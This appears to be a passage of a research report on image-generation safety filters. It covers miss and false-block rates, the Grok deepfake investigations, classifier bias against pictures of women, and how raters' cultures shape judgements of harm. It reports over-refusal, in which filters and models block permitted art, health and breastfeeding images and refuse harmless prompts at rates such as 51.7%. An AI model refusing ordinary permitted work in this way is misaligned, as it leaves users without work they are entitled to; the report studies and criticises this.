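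The comparison has two weaknesses. A low F1 can come from false blocks as well as misses, and GPT-4V's low F1 on hate came mostly from false blocks. Across both collections, the model missed 14.4% of hateful images but wrongly flagged 42.5% of harmless ones. The two collections also contain different subjects, so the generated hateful images may have been harder to classify because of their subjects.

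A smaller experiment deals with the second problem by keeping the content the same. Qu and colleagues took real photographs that the classifiers had recognised as unsafe, made versions that looked increasingly like oil paintings, and arranged others in grids of smaller pictures, a layout common on Lexica. They discarded any version whose content had changed, leaving 17 originals and 153 variations. NudeNet, Q16 and an NSFW detector generally recognised fewer of them as the painted look became stronger or the grid got larger. Some decline was inevitable because the classifiers had recognised all the originals. The gradual fall is better evidence that style and layout matter, though it comes from only 17 originals.

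Training a filter on generated images seems to help it detect harmful ones. The researchers fine-tuned LLaVA, an open vision-language model, on most of their collection. On generated images it scored 0.79, against 0.67 for GPT-4V and 0.48 for a commercial filter from Microsoft. Part of this lead came from testing it on images from the same collection. On a separate set of generated images, it scored 0.68 and GPT-4V scored 0.58.

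One round of retraining will not be enough, because generators keep changing. The Lexica pictures came from early models, and grids and painterly styles may be less typical of what people generate now. Zhang and colleagues found that stronger generators produced risky pictures more reliably, including ones that depend on legible logos or on what two people are doing to each other. A classifier trained on the clumsier pictures of 2022 has had few such examples to learn from. Giakoumoglou and colleagues also suspect that the shift in the pictures contributed to the misses in their test, but they ran the moderation tools only on generated pictures, so they can't tell how much.

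### A swimwear picture with nothing visibly wrong

Better training cannot fix every miss, because whether an image is allowed can depend on who it shows. A service that allows swimwear may still prohibit a realistic picture of a particular woman in a bikini, even if she is in an ordinary pose on a beach.

| Who is in the picture | Permitted? | Deciding fact |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody real | Yes | The model invented her |
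| The user | Yes | She uploaded her own photo to see how the bikini would look |
| A model working for a swimwear shop | Yes | She signed an agreement |
| A former classmate of the user | No | She posted a photo of herself in a coat and never agreed to this |

The four pictures could be nearly identical, so a classifier given only the picture would score them nearly the same. Suppose users upload photos of real people and ask for 1,000 such edits, 100 of them without the person's agreement. A threshold that blocks 30% of the results would block about 30 of the 100 prohibited pictures and 270 of the 900 permitted ones. At any threshold, recall would equal the false-block rate and precision would stay at 10%, which is no better than blocking pictures at random.

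The service can also check whether the user uploaded a photo, which usually distinguishes the invented woman from the real ones. It could compare the face with a verified selfie of the account holder. This would allow the image of the woman trying on a bikini, but it requires collecting biometric data and would not help the swimwear shop. A list of famous faces would protect an actor but not the classmate. A consent statement like Sora's would not stop someone willing to lie.

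The most practical rule is one based on something the service can check. The service could refuse to put anyone in an uploaded photo into more revealing clothes. This would protect the classmate but wrongly block the shopper and the shop. For a general-purpose chatbot, that tradeoff seems reasonable, since a shopper who can't preview a bikini loses far less than someone whose classmates share a fake picture of her. A shop could use a separate service that checks its agreements with the people who model its clothes.

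Harm that depends on a false claim is even harder for filters to catch. A picture of smoke rising from a railway station could be a storyboard for a film or a fake news photo. The user adds the misleading caption after the filter has released the picture, so the filter may have nothing to detect. Visible labels and checks by social networks are more likely to help.

Identity matters for public figures too. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They report that about one in six of the women was "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography. That phrase is broad, but they did find manipulated sexual images currently online for eight members, all women. Another 22 members appeared on pages that put their biography or portrait next to a link to a "nudifier", an app that makes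 fake nude pictures from ordinary photos.

A mainstream image service could add members of parliament to a list of protected faces, but this would make only a limited difference because nudifiers are designed to make the pictures that such a list would block. Shultz and colleagues also want regulators to address the misuse of open-weight models, since users can remove their filters.

### Grok's edits of real people's photos

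The best-known recent case involves Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could ask it to alter photos of real people. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* describes non-consensual sexualised images of women, celebrities, politicians and reportedly minors, made from ordinary photos posted online.

Vergnolle (2026) writes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that Grok generated at least 23,000 CSAM images and that these spread on X. The number comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, and no regulator has confirmed it. Britain's regulator has referred more cautiously to content that "may amount to" intimate image abuse or CSAM.

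That regulator, Ofcom (2026), opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January. By 15 January, X said it had introduced measures to stop the Grok account from creating intimate images of people. Ofcom welcomed this but kept the investigation open. The law firm CMS reports in its note *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes* that Britain's data protection regulator began its own investigation.

The restrictions did not end the problem. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites a Reuters finding that Grok still produced sexualised images of people, even when users said the subjects had not consented. It doesn't give the date of the tests, so they may not describe Grok as it is now. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit generated images were still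 on the platform. This is weaker evidence about the filter, because images can stay online long after a service stops generating similar ones.

Ofcom has also tested the system directly. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, records that Ofcom planned an audit of X and Grok for February and March, in which researchers would use accounts and devices that Ofcom controlled. It also records a decision on 3 February that xAI, Grok's developer, was outside Ofcom's jurisdiction in this case. The investigation therefore concerns X's duties as a social network.

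The latest official source is Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), updated on 14 October. It reports one fault, which under certain conditions let accounts that had not verified their age open pornography that X was supposed to keep from them. X fixed the fault after Ofcom raised it. Ofcom says it was not directly related to the reports about Grok that had prompted the investigation.

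Ofcom then narrowed the case to illegal content, including CSAM and intimate images shared without consent. At that point it had not made even a provisional finding that X broke the law, and it gave no results from the audit. If it finds a breach, it can fine the company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

The European Commission is investigating X as well. Vergnolle studied the three annual risk reports X has produced under the EU's Digital Services Act and found that none mentioned Grok as a possible risk. One report classed the spread of CSAM on X as a "low risk item". A separate EU ban on AI nudification tools took effect in the first week of December 2026.

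### A failed filter or a permissive policy

The harmful images in the Grok case are not enough to show that its filters failed, though people often describe the case that way. If the company's rules allowed users to undress people in photos, a filter that released the results was working as intended, and a more accurate classifier would have changed nothing. If the rules prohibited it but nobody had built a check, the company needed to build one. A filter failed in the sense used for the moderation tools above only if a check ran and passed images that the rules prohibited.

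Vergnolle argues that the company chose speed, edginess and market value over guardrails for Grok, which were "removed, or never built". She cites a report that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, and a lawsuit alleging that xAI left out standard protections. The allegations may be wrong, and a small team could also explain a filter that existed but worked badly.

The requests give her argument some support. A swimwear picture is hard to judge on its own, but Grok also had the uploaded photo and an instruction to undress the person in it. In the Reuters tests, it was even told that the person had not agreed. A simple check on the request could have blocked many of these edits without relying on a classifier to infer consent from the picture.

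X announced restrictions within three days of Ofcom opening its investigation, which suggests that at least some protection had been available all along. Blocking a whole type of edit is much quicker than training a new classifier.

The images Grok made afterwards look more like a filter failure. X had said it would prevent intimate images of people, so any that Grok still made were misses under the company's own stated rule, at least where the new measures applied. Nobody can tell from the public record how bad the failure was, because X has not published how many prohibited images its checks blocked or let through.

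## Harmless images that filters block

A false block occurs when a filter blocks an image that the service's policy permits. If the policy prohibits the image, the filter has worked correctly, even if nearly everyone would call the image harmless. Allowing such an image would require changing the policy.

### A painting, a diagram and a photograph

*PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) contains 28 policies for testing image filters, each with a description and an exact rule. The verdicts below show how four of its nudity policies apply to a painted nude with bare breasts and to a breast self-examination diagram that shows the nipples.

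| Policy | Painted nude | Breast-examination diagram |
|---|---|---|
| General social media | Allowed | Blocked by the rule, allowed by the description |
| Strict family | Blocked | Blocked |
| Medical reference | Blocked | Allowed |
| Creative community | Allowed | Allowed |

Blocking the painting is a false block on the social network but a correct decision on the family service. The diagram is harder to judge on the social network because the policy's description allows medical content, while its exact rule exempts only art, sport and cultural customs. A filter that followed the rule would block the diagram, and whoever wrote the policy would be at fault.

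An exemption also helps only if the filter applies it. Song and colleagues tested models on the same picture under two policies that required opposite verdicts, and counted a success only when the model got both right. ShieldGemma 2 scored 4.5%, GPT-5.4 45.5% and Gemini 3 Flash 50.6%. Random guessing would score about 25%, so ShieldGemma 2 must have usually given the same answer under both policies. The researchers chose pictures close to the policies' boundaries, so ordinary pictures should be easier.

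Song and colleagues' social media policy allows real violence in news records, such as a photograph of an injury, while their school policy blocks it. An image service is most likely to encounter such a photograph when someone uploads it, for example a picture editor who wants to blur a victim's face. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind*, tested such requests on 330 unsafe pictures from 11 categories. Image-editing systems from Google and OpenAI blocked about 20% of requests to obscure or anonymise something, only slightly less than the 24% and 22% they blocked of neutral requests, such as brightening the same pictures. The study recorded only each system's final decision, which could have come from a prompt filter, an output filter or the model itself.

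### The 2024 audit of classifiers for sexual content

Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024), in *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, measured how often three classifiers flagged harmless photographs of different groups of people. They presented the audit at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing. The classifiers were:

- NSFW-CNN, a neural network that the makers of a dataset called RedCaps had used to filter their images;
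- CLIP-classifier, a small network that works from CLIP embeddings, which LAION offered to users of its LAION-5B dataset;
- CLIP-distance, which is the Stable Diffusion filter.

The photographs came from two public collections, Google Conceptual Captions (pictures from the web) and MSCOCO (mostly everyday scenes). Annotators had already recorded the apparent gender and skin tone of the people in them. Leu and colleagues treated every photograph as safe, so they counted each flag as a mistake.

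| Classifier | Women, web pictures | Men, web pictures | Women, everyday scenes | Men, everyday scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW-CNN | 1.2% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| CLIP-classifier | 18.5% | 0.7% | 5.1% | 0.8% |
| CLIP-distance | 5.5% | 4.1% | 1.2% | 1.2% |

CLIP-classifier flagged women in the web pictures 28 times as often as men. Most of the women were doing ordinary things such as playing sport, eating or posing for a camera. The classifier made one mistake on 11,685 pictures without people.

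Leu and colleagues also mapped which parts of a picture most influenced the score. For CLIP-classifier, it was usually the face. In one picture, the map centred on a woman's face, although the man beside her showed much more skin. The Stable Diffusion filter, which had blocked Donald Trump in swimwear but not Joe Biden, showed little difference between women and men here. But it flagged sausages, bananas and doughnuts, presumably because their shapes resemble something named in its list of sexual phrases.

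Error rates also varied by age. CLIP-classifier flagged 12.3% of web pictures of people aged 15 to 29, against 3.5% for those aged 30 to 64. The Stable Diffusion filter had its highest error rate, 9.1%, on children up to 14. Many of the flagged children were babies in nappies or without clothes, and the filter's stricter thresholds for pictures of children may have contributed. All three classifiers flagged people with lighter skin more often than people with darker skin, but the researchers advise caution because the lighter-skinned group was about eight times as large.

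Some of the web pictures of women may have been more suggestive than those of men, which would exaggerate the gap. This is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because CLIP-classifier still flagged women six times as often as men in everyday scenes. The audit did not measure recall, so it cannot show whether the classifiers with more false flags also caught more pornography.

Developers used classifiers like these to clean training data, and Leu and colleagues argue that this removes pictures of women from datasets that already contain too few. Their sample of web pictures had 1.75 pictures of men for each picture of women, and deleting everything that CLIP-classifier flagged would raise the ratio to about 2.14. A generator trained on the remaining pictures might draw women less often or less well, but the researchers did not train one to test this.

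Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the audit on newer classifiers, but researchers still use such classifiers as measuring tools. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026), for example, compares how often a detector flags generated pictures of women and men. If the detector mistakenly flags women more often than men, the comparison will overstate how much the generator sexualises women.

### Published rules and what services blocked

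In *Exploring the Boundaries of Content Moderation in Text-to-Image Generation*, Riccio, Curto and Oliver (2024) compared the guidelines of Stability AI, OpenAI, Midjourney, Microsoft and Adobe with the behaviour of five models. These were three Stability AI models, Midjourney and DALL·E 3 (used through Microsoft's Bing). The researchers wrote 161 prompts about people and subjects that carry social stigma. About 24% of the 805 attempts were moderated in some way, most often with a rejected prompt.

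A few of the blocks came from output filters. Two models generated an image for "a person with severe acne" and then classified it as unsafe, and two did the same for "an obese person". None of the guidelines lists skin conditions or body weight, so these look like classifier mistakes. A provider could argue that the images were "shocking", since all five companies prohibit shocking content and the term is vague enough to cover almost anything.

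Four of the five models, all except Midjourney, rejected the prompts for "a breastfeeding baby" and a pole dancer. None of the five blocked the prompts for an assassin or a mafia boss.

All five rejected any prompt containing the word "nude", even one for an image of museum visitors looking at a nude sculpture. OpenAI and Midjourney prohibited all nudity, explicit or not, so their rules arguably covered such an image. Stability AI's guidelines mentioned only explicit nudity, so its block was a mistake. When the prompt avoided the word, Stability AI's models produced nude versions of Botticelli's *The Birth of Venus* that passed the output check.

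Riccio and colleagues consider DALL·E 3's blocks on political figures consistent with OpenAI's guidelines, the only ones to list politics. But they used DALL·E 3 through Bing, and Microsoft's guidelines did not mention politics, so Bing users had no published rule to consult. The researchers also did not repeat prompts with different seeds, so a single blocked portrait may have been due to chance.

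Cheng, Huang and colleagues later ran a larger test, *OVERT* (2025), with 1,800 harmless prompts that sounded risky. DALL·E 3 refused 18.5% of them through OpenAI's developer interface and 51.7% through ChatGPT, so the same image model can come with very different safeguards. FLUX1.1 Pro, at its strictest setting, blocked 35.9% overall and 86.5% of the prompts about violence. Cheng and colleagues attribute its blocks to a check on the finished image. All of these models are now old, and the percentages would be much lower for ordinary prompts.

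### How training labels produce these errors

A classifier learns whatever separates the pictures labelled unsafe from those labelled safe, which may not be what the labels describe. Suppose a training set has 1,000 pornographic pictures, 900 of them showing women, and 1,000 safe pictures, 200 showing women and 800 showing men. A classifier that ignored nudity and flagged every woman would be right about 1,700 of the 2,000 pictures, or 85%. It would make errors because the set has too few safe pictures of women, even though every label is correct. One would expect training data like this to make a classifier focus on women's faces, as CLIP-classifier does.

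The labels can also be wrong, and some developers let software assign them. *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (Riccio, Curto and colleagues, 2024) reports that NudeNet was first trained on 160,000 images labelled by Yahoo's classifier. If that classifier mislabelled paintings as pornography, NudeNet could learn to do the same. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) describes a newer detector from the company Freepik, trained on 100,000 synthetically labelled images.

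Riccio and colleagues ran art through NudeNet, Yahoo's classifier and one from the dating app Bumble. The classifiers flagged between 21.5% and 47.9% of 143 contemporary works that online platforms had censored, and between 7.4% and 35.8% of 3,173 nudes from the online collection WikiArt. Bumble's classifier flagged the least art, but it missed 28% of the pornography in the test. The researchers counted every artistic nude as safe, though a strict policy would not.

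Retraining all three classifiers on WikiArt nudes and pornography raised their accuracy on new pictures from those two sources above 95%. But each retrained classifier accepted only about 60% of the censored works, and Bumble's had accepted 78.5% before retraining. Contemporary nude photographs probably look more like pornography than like the paintings on WikiArt, so training on more labelled paintings did not help.

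More varied training examples may help more. Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, studied a prompt filter that wrongly flagged 15.6% of harmless prompts in standard American English and 43.8% of the same prompts in Chicano English. Training it on equal amounts of each dialect reduced the gap. Training an image classifier on equal numbers of safe pictures of women and men could plausibly reduce a similar gap, but the study tested only text.

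### What an average hides

A filter can have a low false-block rate overall and a very high one for a small group, because the average mostly reflects the larger group. The figures below are invented.

| Permitted pictures | Number | Blocked | False-block rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breastfeeding and breast health | 200 | 80 | 40% |
| Everything else | 9,800 | 98 | 1% |
| Total | 10,000 | 178 | 1.8% |

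A developer who saw only the 1.8% average would probably be satisfied, even though a midwife using the service would have two in every five of her pictures blocked. If the rate for her pictures doubled to 80%, the average would rise only to 2.6%. In a real example from the FAccT audit, CLIP-classifier's average on the web pictures was between 7% and 8%, but its rate was 18.5% for women and 0.7% for men.

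The remedy is to measure each group separately, with enough pictures of each. The 200 health pictures in the table are enough to measure a rate as high as 40%, but a random sample of 200 pictures from the whole service would include only about four health pictures.

### Should a service accept more false blocks?

The argument for accepting mistaken blocks is that some harms can't be undone. Once a user has a sexual picture of a child or of a former classmate, the service cannot get it back, whereas someone whose harmless picture is blocked usually loses a minute or two. A low blocking threshold can therefore be the right choice even if, as the earlier base-rate calculation showed, most of the blocks are mistakes.

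This argument holds only if a wrongly blocked user can try again. Trying again works when a random seed happened to produce an image that the filter blocked, but a classifier that associates breasts with pornography will keep blocking the midwife. Rewording the prompt doesn't reliably help either. When Cheng and colleagues had a language model reword harmless prompts to avoid refusals, the new version kept the original meaning for 66% of prompts in the sexual category and 44% of those about illegal activities.

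Wrongful blocking therefore affects the same people repeatedly. Artists lose work, health educators lose diagrams, and filters block women's pictures more often than men's. Riccio and colleagues argue that blocking pictures of childbirth and menstruation also reinforces the idea that these subjects are shameful. They did not measure that effect, but it is plausible for a service with millions of users.

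Filters that refuse more harmless requests also don't always stop more harmful ones. Cheng and colleagues found that the two refusal rates generally rose together across the services and categories they tested. Yet DALL·E 3's developer interface refused about half as many harmless prompts as FLUX1.1 Pro and slightly more of the harmful ones (57.2% against 54.6%). A company in FLUX's position could have improved its filter before asking users to accept more mistakes.

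The case for accepting more false blocks is stronger for CSAM and sexual images of real people, but it doesn't extend to banning or reporting users. Being unable to edit a beach photo of a toddler harms a parent far less than losing an account or being reported to the police. A service should therefore require much stronger evidence, including a human review, to ban or report someone than to block an image.

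The case against blocking is stronger for images of art, health and history, at least on a service for adults. If the filter wrongly releases a painted nude, the person who sees it is normally the one who asked for it. News pictures are an intermediate case, because a realistic picture of an invented injury could mislead people. But blocking an editor's request to blur a victim's face protects nobody, since the original photograph still shows the face.

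## How judgements of harm differ between cultures

People who label the same picture often disagree about whether it is harmful, partly along cultural lines. Developers usually reduce these ratings to one label per picture before they train a classifier. The resulting filter applies the view recorded in those labels, and its scores don't show who disagreed.

### From 30 ratings to one label

Suppose a developer asks 30 people to rate a generated picture of muddy boots on top of a holy book. Six of them share a culture in which this is a serious insult, and they all call the picture unsafe, while the other 24 see only an untidy table.

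| Raters | Unsafe | Safe | Share unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| The six | 6 | 0 | 100% |
| Everyone else | 0 | 24 | 0% |
| All 30 | 6 | 24 | 20% |

The majority label is "safe", so training pushes the classifier's score for this picture and similar ones towards zero. If the majority outvotes the six on thousands of pictures, the classifier learns to treat what they object to as harmless. Testing won't reveal the problem, because the test labels normally come from the same kind of vote, so releasing the picture counts as correct.

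Averaging raters' scores can hide strong objections from a minority. Giakoumoglou and colleagues used their raters' mean score as the correct answer when they tested moderation tools. On a scale from 0 to 4, if six of 30 raters give a picture a 4 and the other 24 give it a 0, the mean is 0.8. A picture that all 30 found very slightly harmful, scoring it 1, would be rated more harmful. A developer could instead train on the share of "unsafe" votes, which is 20% for the first picture. That share shows that some raters objected, but not whether they had anything in common, such as a shared culture.

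Real safety evaluations often collect only three to five ratings per picture (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025, *Whose View of Safety?*). If the developer picked five of the 30 people at random, there would be a 30% chance of picking none of the six, and only a 4% chance of picking the three or more needed to change the label.

### DIVE: the same pictures rated by 30 groups

Rastogi and colleagues built a dataset called DIVE to record such disagreements. It contains 1,000 prompt-picture pairs from Adversarial Nibbler, a public challenge in which people looked for harmless-sounding prompts that produced unsafe pictures. The researchers favoured pairs on which raters trained in safety policy had already disagreed.

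The raters were 637 people, spread almost evenly over 30 combinations of gender, age group and ethnicity. A later analysis dropped one who lived in Mexico, leaving 636. Each person rated about 50 pairs from 0 to 4, once for harm to themselves and once for harm to others.

| Raters | Mean harm to themselves | Mean harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 1.08 | 1.33 |
| Men | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Black | 1.20 | 1.35 |
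| South Asian | 1.04 | 1.36 |
| East Asian | 0.91 | 1.24 |
| Latinx | 0.90 | 1.32 |
| White | 0.77 | 1.15 |

The differences between demographic groups are real but modest. When raters scored how harmful content was to themselves, a Black rater had roughly a 57% chance of giving a higher score than a White rater, where 50% would mean no difference. The figure for women compared with men was 55%. Between the youngest and oldest age groups it was 50.3%, which is statistically significant but too small to matter in practice.

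Small average differences between groups can still change the labels of particular pictures. The researchers repeatedly drew five ratings from one group and five from everyone else, then averaged each set. The South Asian, Latinx and Black groups each flagged 24 to 28 of the 450 pictures about bias (about 5% to 6%) that the remaining raters would probably have passed.

Existing safeguards did badly on pictures about bias. ShieldGemma 2, LlavaGuard and the policy-trained raters all passed 307 of the 450, and each missed many that the DIVE raters considered harmful. They usually did better on explicit pictures. The researchers had no demographic data on the policy-trained raters, so they could not tell whether training or background explained why those raters' judgements differed from the DIVE raters'.

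A more diverse group of raters does not always make a filter stricter. In an earlier report on the project, *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2024) found that the policy-trained raters marked many pictures as violent that the diverse group did not.

DIVE's main limitation is that its raters all had to live in the United Kingdom or the United States. They also had to speak fluent English and have some education beyond school. They were born in 50 different countries, but a South Asian rater in Leicester may judge a picture quite differently from one in Lahore. DIVE is therefore better evidence about ethnic groups in two rich countries than about cultures around the world.

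### What the categories left out

The DIVE form let raters mark a picture as biased, explicit or violent, and add comments. Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *Just a strange pic*, analysed the 5,372 comments, many of which described harms that the three categories don't cover. Fear was the most common emotion, with 233 mentions, some of them about pictures that the rater had not marked as harmful. Other raters objected to distorted faces and misplaced limbs, which developers would normally treat as a quality problem. Some worried that an accident scene would bring back someone else's trauma.

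Raters disagreed about an image generated from a prompt for red paint over a sleeping man. They marked it as violent 28 times and as not harmful four times. Several explained that the paint looked like blood, while others accepted the prompt's description of it as paint. An output filter that receives only the image does not have that description, so it cannot identify why the raters disagreed.

Raters also judged the prompts, and some wrote that a picture was fine but the prompt was racist. If their harm scores reflected the prompt, a classifier trained on the pictures alone would learn to flag harmless images. OpenAI had the same problem when it labelled DALL·E 3's training images by prompt. Nudity distorted the labels in a different way, because it tended to outweigh other concerns. A rater who would otherwise have objected to the stereotype in a sexualised picture of a secretary might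 just label it "explicit".

In one case, the prompt invoked a racial slur. Every Black rater called the picture safe and every other rater called it unsafe, although Black raters on average gave the highest scores for harm to themselves. The sample is small, since only about six Black people rated a typical picture. Still, the case is a good argument against automatically blocking a picture whenever anyone objects, because that rule would block this one on behalf of people who saw no harm in it.

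Adding categories could help filters handle some of these differences. *Pluralis v0.1* (2026), a benchmark for models' answers about images, lists cultural appropriateness separately from safety hazards. Its cultural examples include breaking customs about chopsticks or gifts. A filter with the same separation could warn about breaches of etiquette and block only more serious harm.

### Does culture add anything to age, gender and ethnicity?

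In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) looked for safety datasets that recorded where raters came from as well as their demographics. Their keyword search returned 1,062 candidates, but they found only eight suitable datasets in all. Six contain only text. In the other two, DIVE and CulturalFrames, people judged whether generated images were stereotypical.

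The researchers sorted raters' countries into cultural zones using the Inglehart-Welzel map. The map places countries on two scales based on the World Values Survey, one from traditional to secular values and the other from valuing security to valuing self-expression. The zones follow values more than geography, so the Philippines belongs to the "Latin America" zone.

To predict a rating, their statistical model starts with the average of all ratings, then adds an amount for how harmful people generally found the item and another for how strict the rater generally is. For example, if the average is 1.0, the item adds 0.8 and the rater's strictness adds 0.3, the predicted rating is 2.1. The model treats any difference between the predicted and actual ratings as random variation.

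The researchers then tested what could explain the strictness by adding age, gender and ethnicity to the model, and then cultural zone. If people from this rater's zone are typically 0.1 stricter than others of the same age, gender and ethnicity, the zone accounts for 0.1 of the 0.3.

Adding cultural zone improved the predictions by more than chance would explain in six of the eight datasets, but the improvement was small. It reduced the unexplained variance between raters by 4.6% on average. The reduction was 18.5% for CulturalFrames and averaged about 2.7% for the other seven datasets.

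DIVE was one of the two exceptions. Cultural zone predicted its ratings when used alone, but added nothing once the model included age, gender and ethnicity. This is unsurprising, since ethnicity is already a good indicator of where a rater in Britain or America comes from. The evidence on images therefore depends on CulturalFrames, which did not record ethnicity and had raters from each culture judge a different set of pictures, so the differences between zones may be partly due to the pictures. For images, the evidence that culture has a separate effect is weaker than "six of eight" suggests.

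The small percentages are also incomplete, because they measure only how strict people are overall. Two cultures could have the same average rating even if one were offended by boots on a holy book and the other by a racial caricature. This model would show no difference between them, even though they disagreed about both pictures.

### About one item in ten

To find disagreements over particular items, Saakyan and colleagues divided raters into four groups according to which half of each value scale their country fell in. They then estimated the probability that most people in each group would call an item unsafe. They counted an item as culturally sensitive if it was more likely than not that one group would call it unsafe and all the others would call it safe. If that group were left out of the rater pool, the item would be labelled "safe".

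On average, about 10% of items met this test in the six datasets with enough overlapping ratings. In DIVE, the rate was 13.9% (123 of 887 pictures). In one of the text datasets, all five raters from a traditional group objected to an angry comment about the Catholic Church, while none of the eight from a secular group did. In another text dataset, 11 of 15 raters from a group that values self-expression objected to praise for Uganda's fight against homosexuality, compared with one of five from a group that puts security first.

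The 10% figure is rough because the method accepts groups with as few as three ratings. If two of three people in one group call an item unsafe and none of three in another do, the method gives a probability of 0.64 and the item counts. If one of the two objectors had answered differently, the probability would be 0.29 and the item would not count. The boots example would score about 0.99. When the researchers required a probability above 0.7, the average fell to 3.4% and DIVE's rate to 5.6%. DIVE's pictures also came from a pool of disputed pictures, so neither percentage applies to the ordinary output of an image service.

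Once such an item is found, developers still have to decide what the filter should do with it. Saakyan and colleagues warn that always siding with the group that objects could lead to excessive blocking and censorship. Deferring to a local majority could instead let harmful content through, as with the comment about Uganda, because the people it threatens may be a minority where they live.

### Moral concerns behind offence

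In *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (2024), Davani, Díaz and colleagues asked 4,309 people in 21 countries to rate how offensive social media comments were, to investigate why people from different places disagree. The study used only English text, so it can only suggest how people might judge images. Its ratings are also one of the eight datasets that Saakyan and colleagues analysed, so the two studies are not independent.

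The average rating on a five-point scale starting at 0 was 1.19 in the Arab countries and 1.13 in Latin America, compared with 0.80 in both Oceania and a group made up of China, Japan, South Korea and Vietnam. Differences in age, gender or social status did not explain these gaps.

Participants also completed a questionnaire about six kinds of moral concern. Two of these, Care (avoiding physical and emotional harm to others) and Purity (avoiding bodily or spiritual degradation), helped to explain the regional differences. In most regions, people who scored higher on these concerns rated the comments as more offensive. The boots on the holy book would be a typical Purity case because they soil something sacred without hurting anyone.

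Differences between individuals accounted for 39.5% of the variation in ratings, compared with 2.9% for country and 0.7% for region. A developer who recruits one person from each of 21 countries will therefore learn very little about how judgements differ between those countries.

Davani and colleagues also argue that a person's own values matter more than their country's norms, but their evidence for this is less clear. A person who scored one point above their country's average on Care gave ratings 0.14 higher. The estimated effect of the country's average was larger, at 0.27, but 21 countries are too few to estimate it precisely.

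Some evidence suggests that the same concerns affect judgements of images. Wang and colleagues used a language model to identify moral concerns in the comments on DIVE's images. Comments expressing Care or Purity were associated with higher harm scores and less agreement between raters. The other four concerns had no significant link to agreement.

### Is the disagreement just careless rating?

When paid raters rush, researchers can mistake the noise in their answers for cultural differences. Some of DIVE's raters were careless. Rastogi and colleagues excluded 20 people from the main results for giving too few answers or skipping checks, then reviewed others whose answers looked rushed or formulaic.

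But carelessness alone would not divide people by group. If six of the 30 people in the first example had clicked "unsafe" at random, the chance that they were exactly the six from one culture would be 1 in 593,775.

The DIVE researchers divided the agreement within each group by that group's agreement with everyone else. If raters clicked at random, the ratio should be about 1. It was 1.38 for Black raters in the youngest age group and 1.29 for Black millennials. Both remained significant after the researchers corrected for the number of groups they compared.

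Most groups had ratios close to 1, and overall agreement was only 0.24, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Even young Black raters reached only 0.33 among themselves. Group membership explains a small part of the disagreement, and carelessness could explain some of the rest.

Checks for carelessness can also miss some careless participants. Davani and colleagues included five plainly harmless comments and removed participants who misjudged them, which catches people who click at random but not those who answer "not offensive" every time. This matters for the results from China, where the average was below 0.6. The researchers suspect that whom they recruited there may be part of the reason, and they confirmed that the regional differences remain when those participants are excluded.

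Raters could also disagree because the question they are asked is vague. Davani and colleagues gave half of their participants a definition of extremely offensive language. In that group, the differences between regions were smaller but still significant. A clearly written policy should therefore reduce disagreement between raters but not eliminate it.

### Can language models replace the missing raters?

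Recruiting people from many cultures is expensive, so developers may want a language model to imitate them. *CuRSE-Bench* (2026) similarly uses personas from six regions to score the harm of text-to-image prompts. Each persona scored its own region's culture-specific items 0.58 to 1.35 points higher than the other personas did. One would expect people to do the same, but persona scores cannot confirm that they would.

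In comparisons so far, models have imitated human raters poorly. Rastogi and colleagues asked a small Gemma model to rate the images in DIVE. Its correlation with human ratings was about 0.02 without demographic information and 0.23 when the prompt described the kind of person to imitate. The improvement may have little to do with demographics, because among the published prompts, only the version with demographic details defines 0 as safe and 4 as very unsafe.

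Saakyan and colleagues tested four models on text, two trained on human ratings and two only prompted. The models predicted whether each of the four value groups would call an item unsafe. On two datasets, they did better than a rule that labels every item "unsafe". On the third, the only one with ratings from all four groups, they did not consistently beat that rule. All four were small models or ran at a low-effort setting, so stronger ones might do better, but a developer would still need real ratings from each group to check.

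Models were slightly more useful for deciding which items to show to people. A trained Gemma model separated culturally sensitive comments from those that every group considered safe with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.72, compared with 0.67 for labelling every comment sensitive. This ability did not transfer to two other text datasets, so a developer would have to pay a varied group of human raters before the model could save any money on rating.

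## One filter under different laws and norms

A service has to release or block each picture even when its raters disagree, and it has to obey laws that differ between countries. This is difficult partly because people call a picture "prohibited" for three different reasons.

### Three meanings of "prohibited"

Legislators and courts decide whether a picture is illegal in a particular place, and their decision often depends on what someone does with the picture, such as displaying it in public.

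A service's policy may be stricter than the law. Google, for example, prohibits sexually explicit images on its cloud image service, although many countries allow adults to make and view them.

A picture can also offend a community without breaking any law or policy. Members of the community often disagree about whether a picture is offensive, and nobody has the authority to decide for all of them.

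An output filter applies only its policy, so a company that wants it to enforce a law or custom must first write that into the policy. If the policy's writers misread the law or misjudge the custom, the filter will enforce the wrong rule even if its classifier is perfect.

### Four hard examples

The swastika takes up two rows because its meaning depends so heavily on the setting.

| Picture | Law | Service policy | Community |
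|---|---|---|---|
| Swastika on a Hindu or Buddhist temple | Probably legal in Germany | Depends on whether a ban on hate symbols exempts religion | Sacred to worshippers, alarming to some other viewers |
| Swastika on a Nazi flag | Illegal to display publicly in Germany, with exceptions | Often banned, except in news or history | Deeply offensive to most people |
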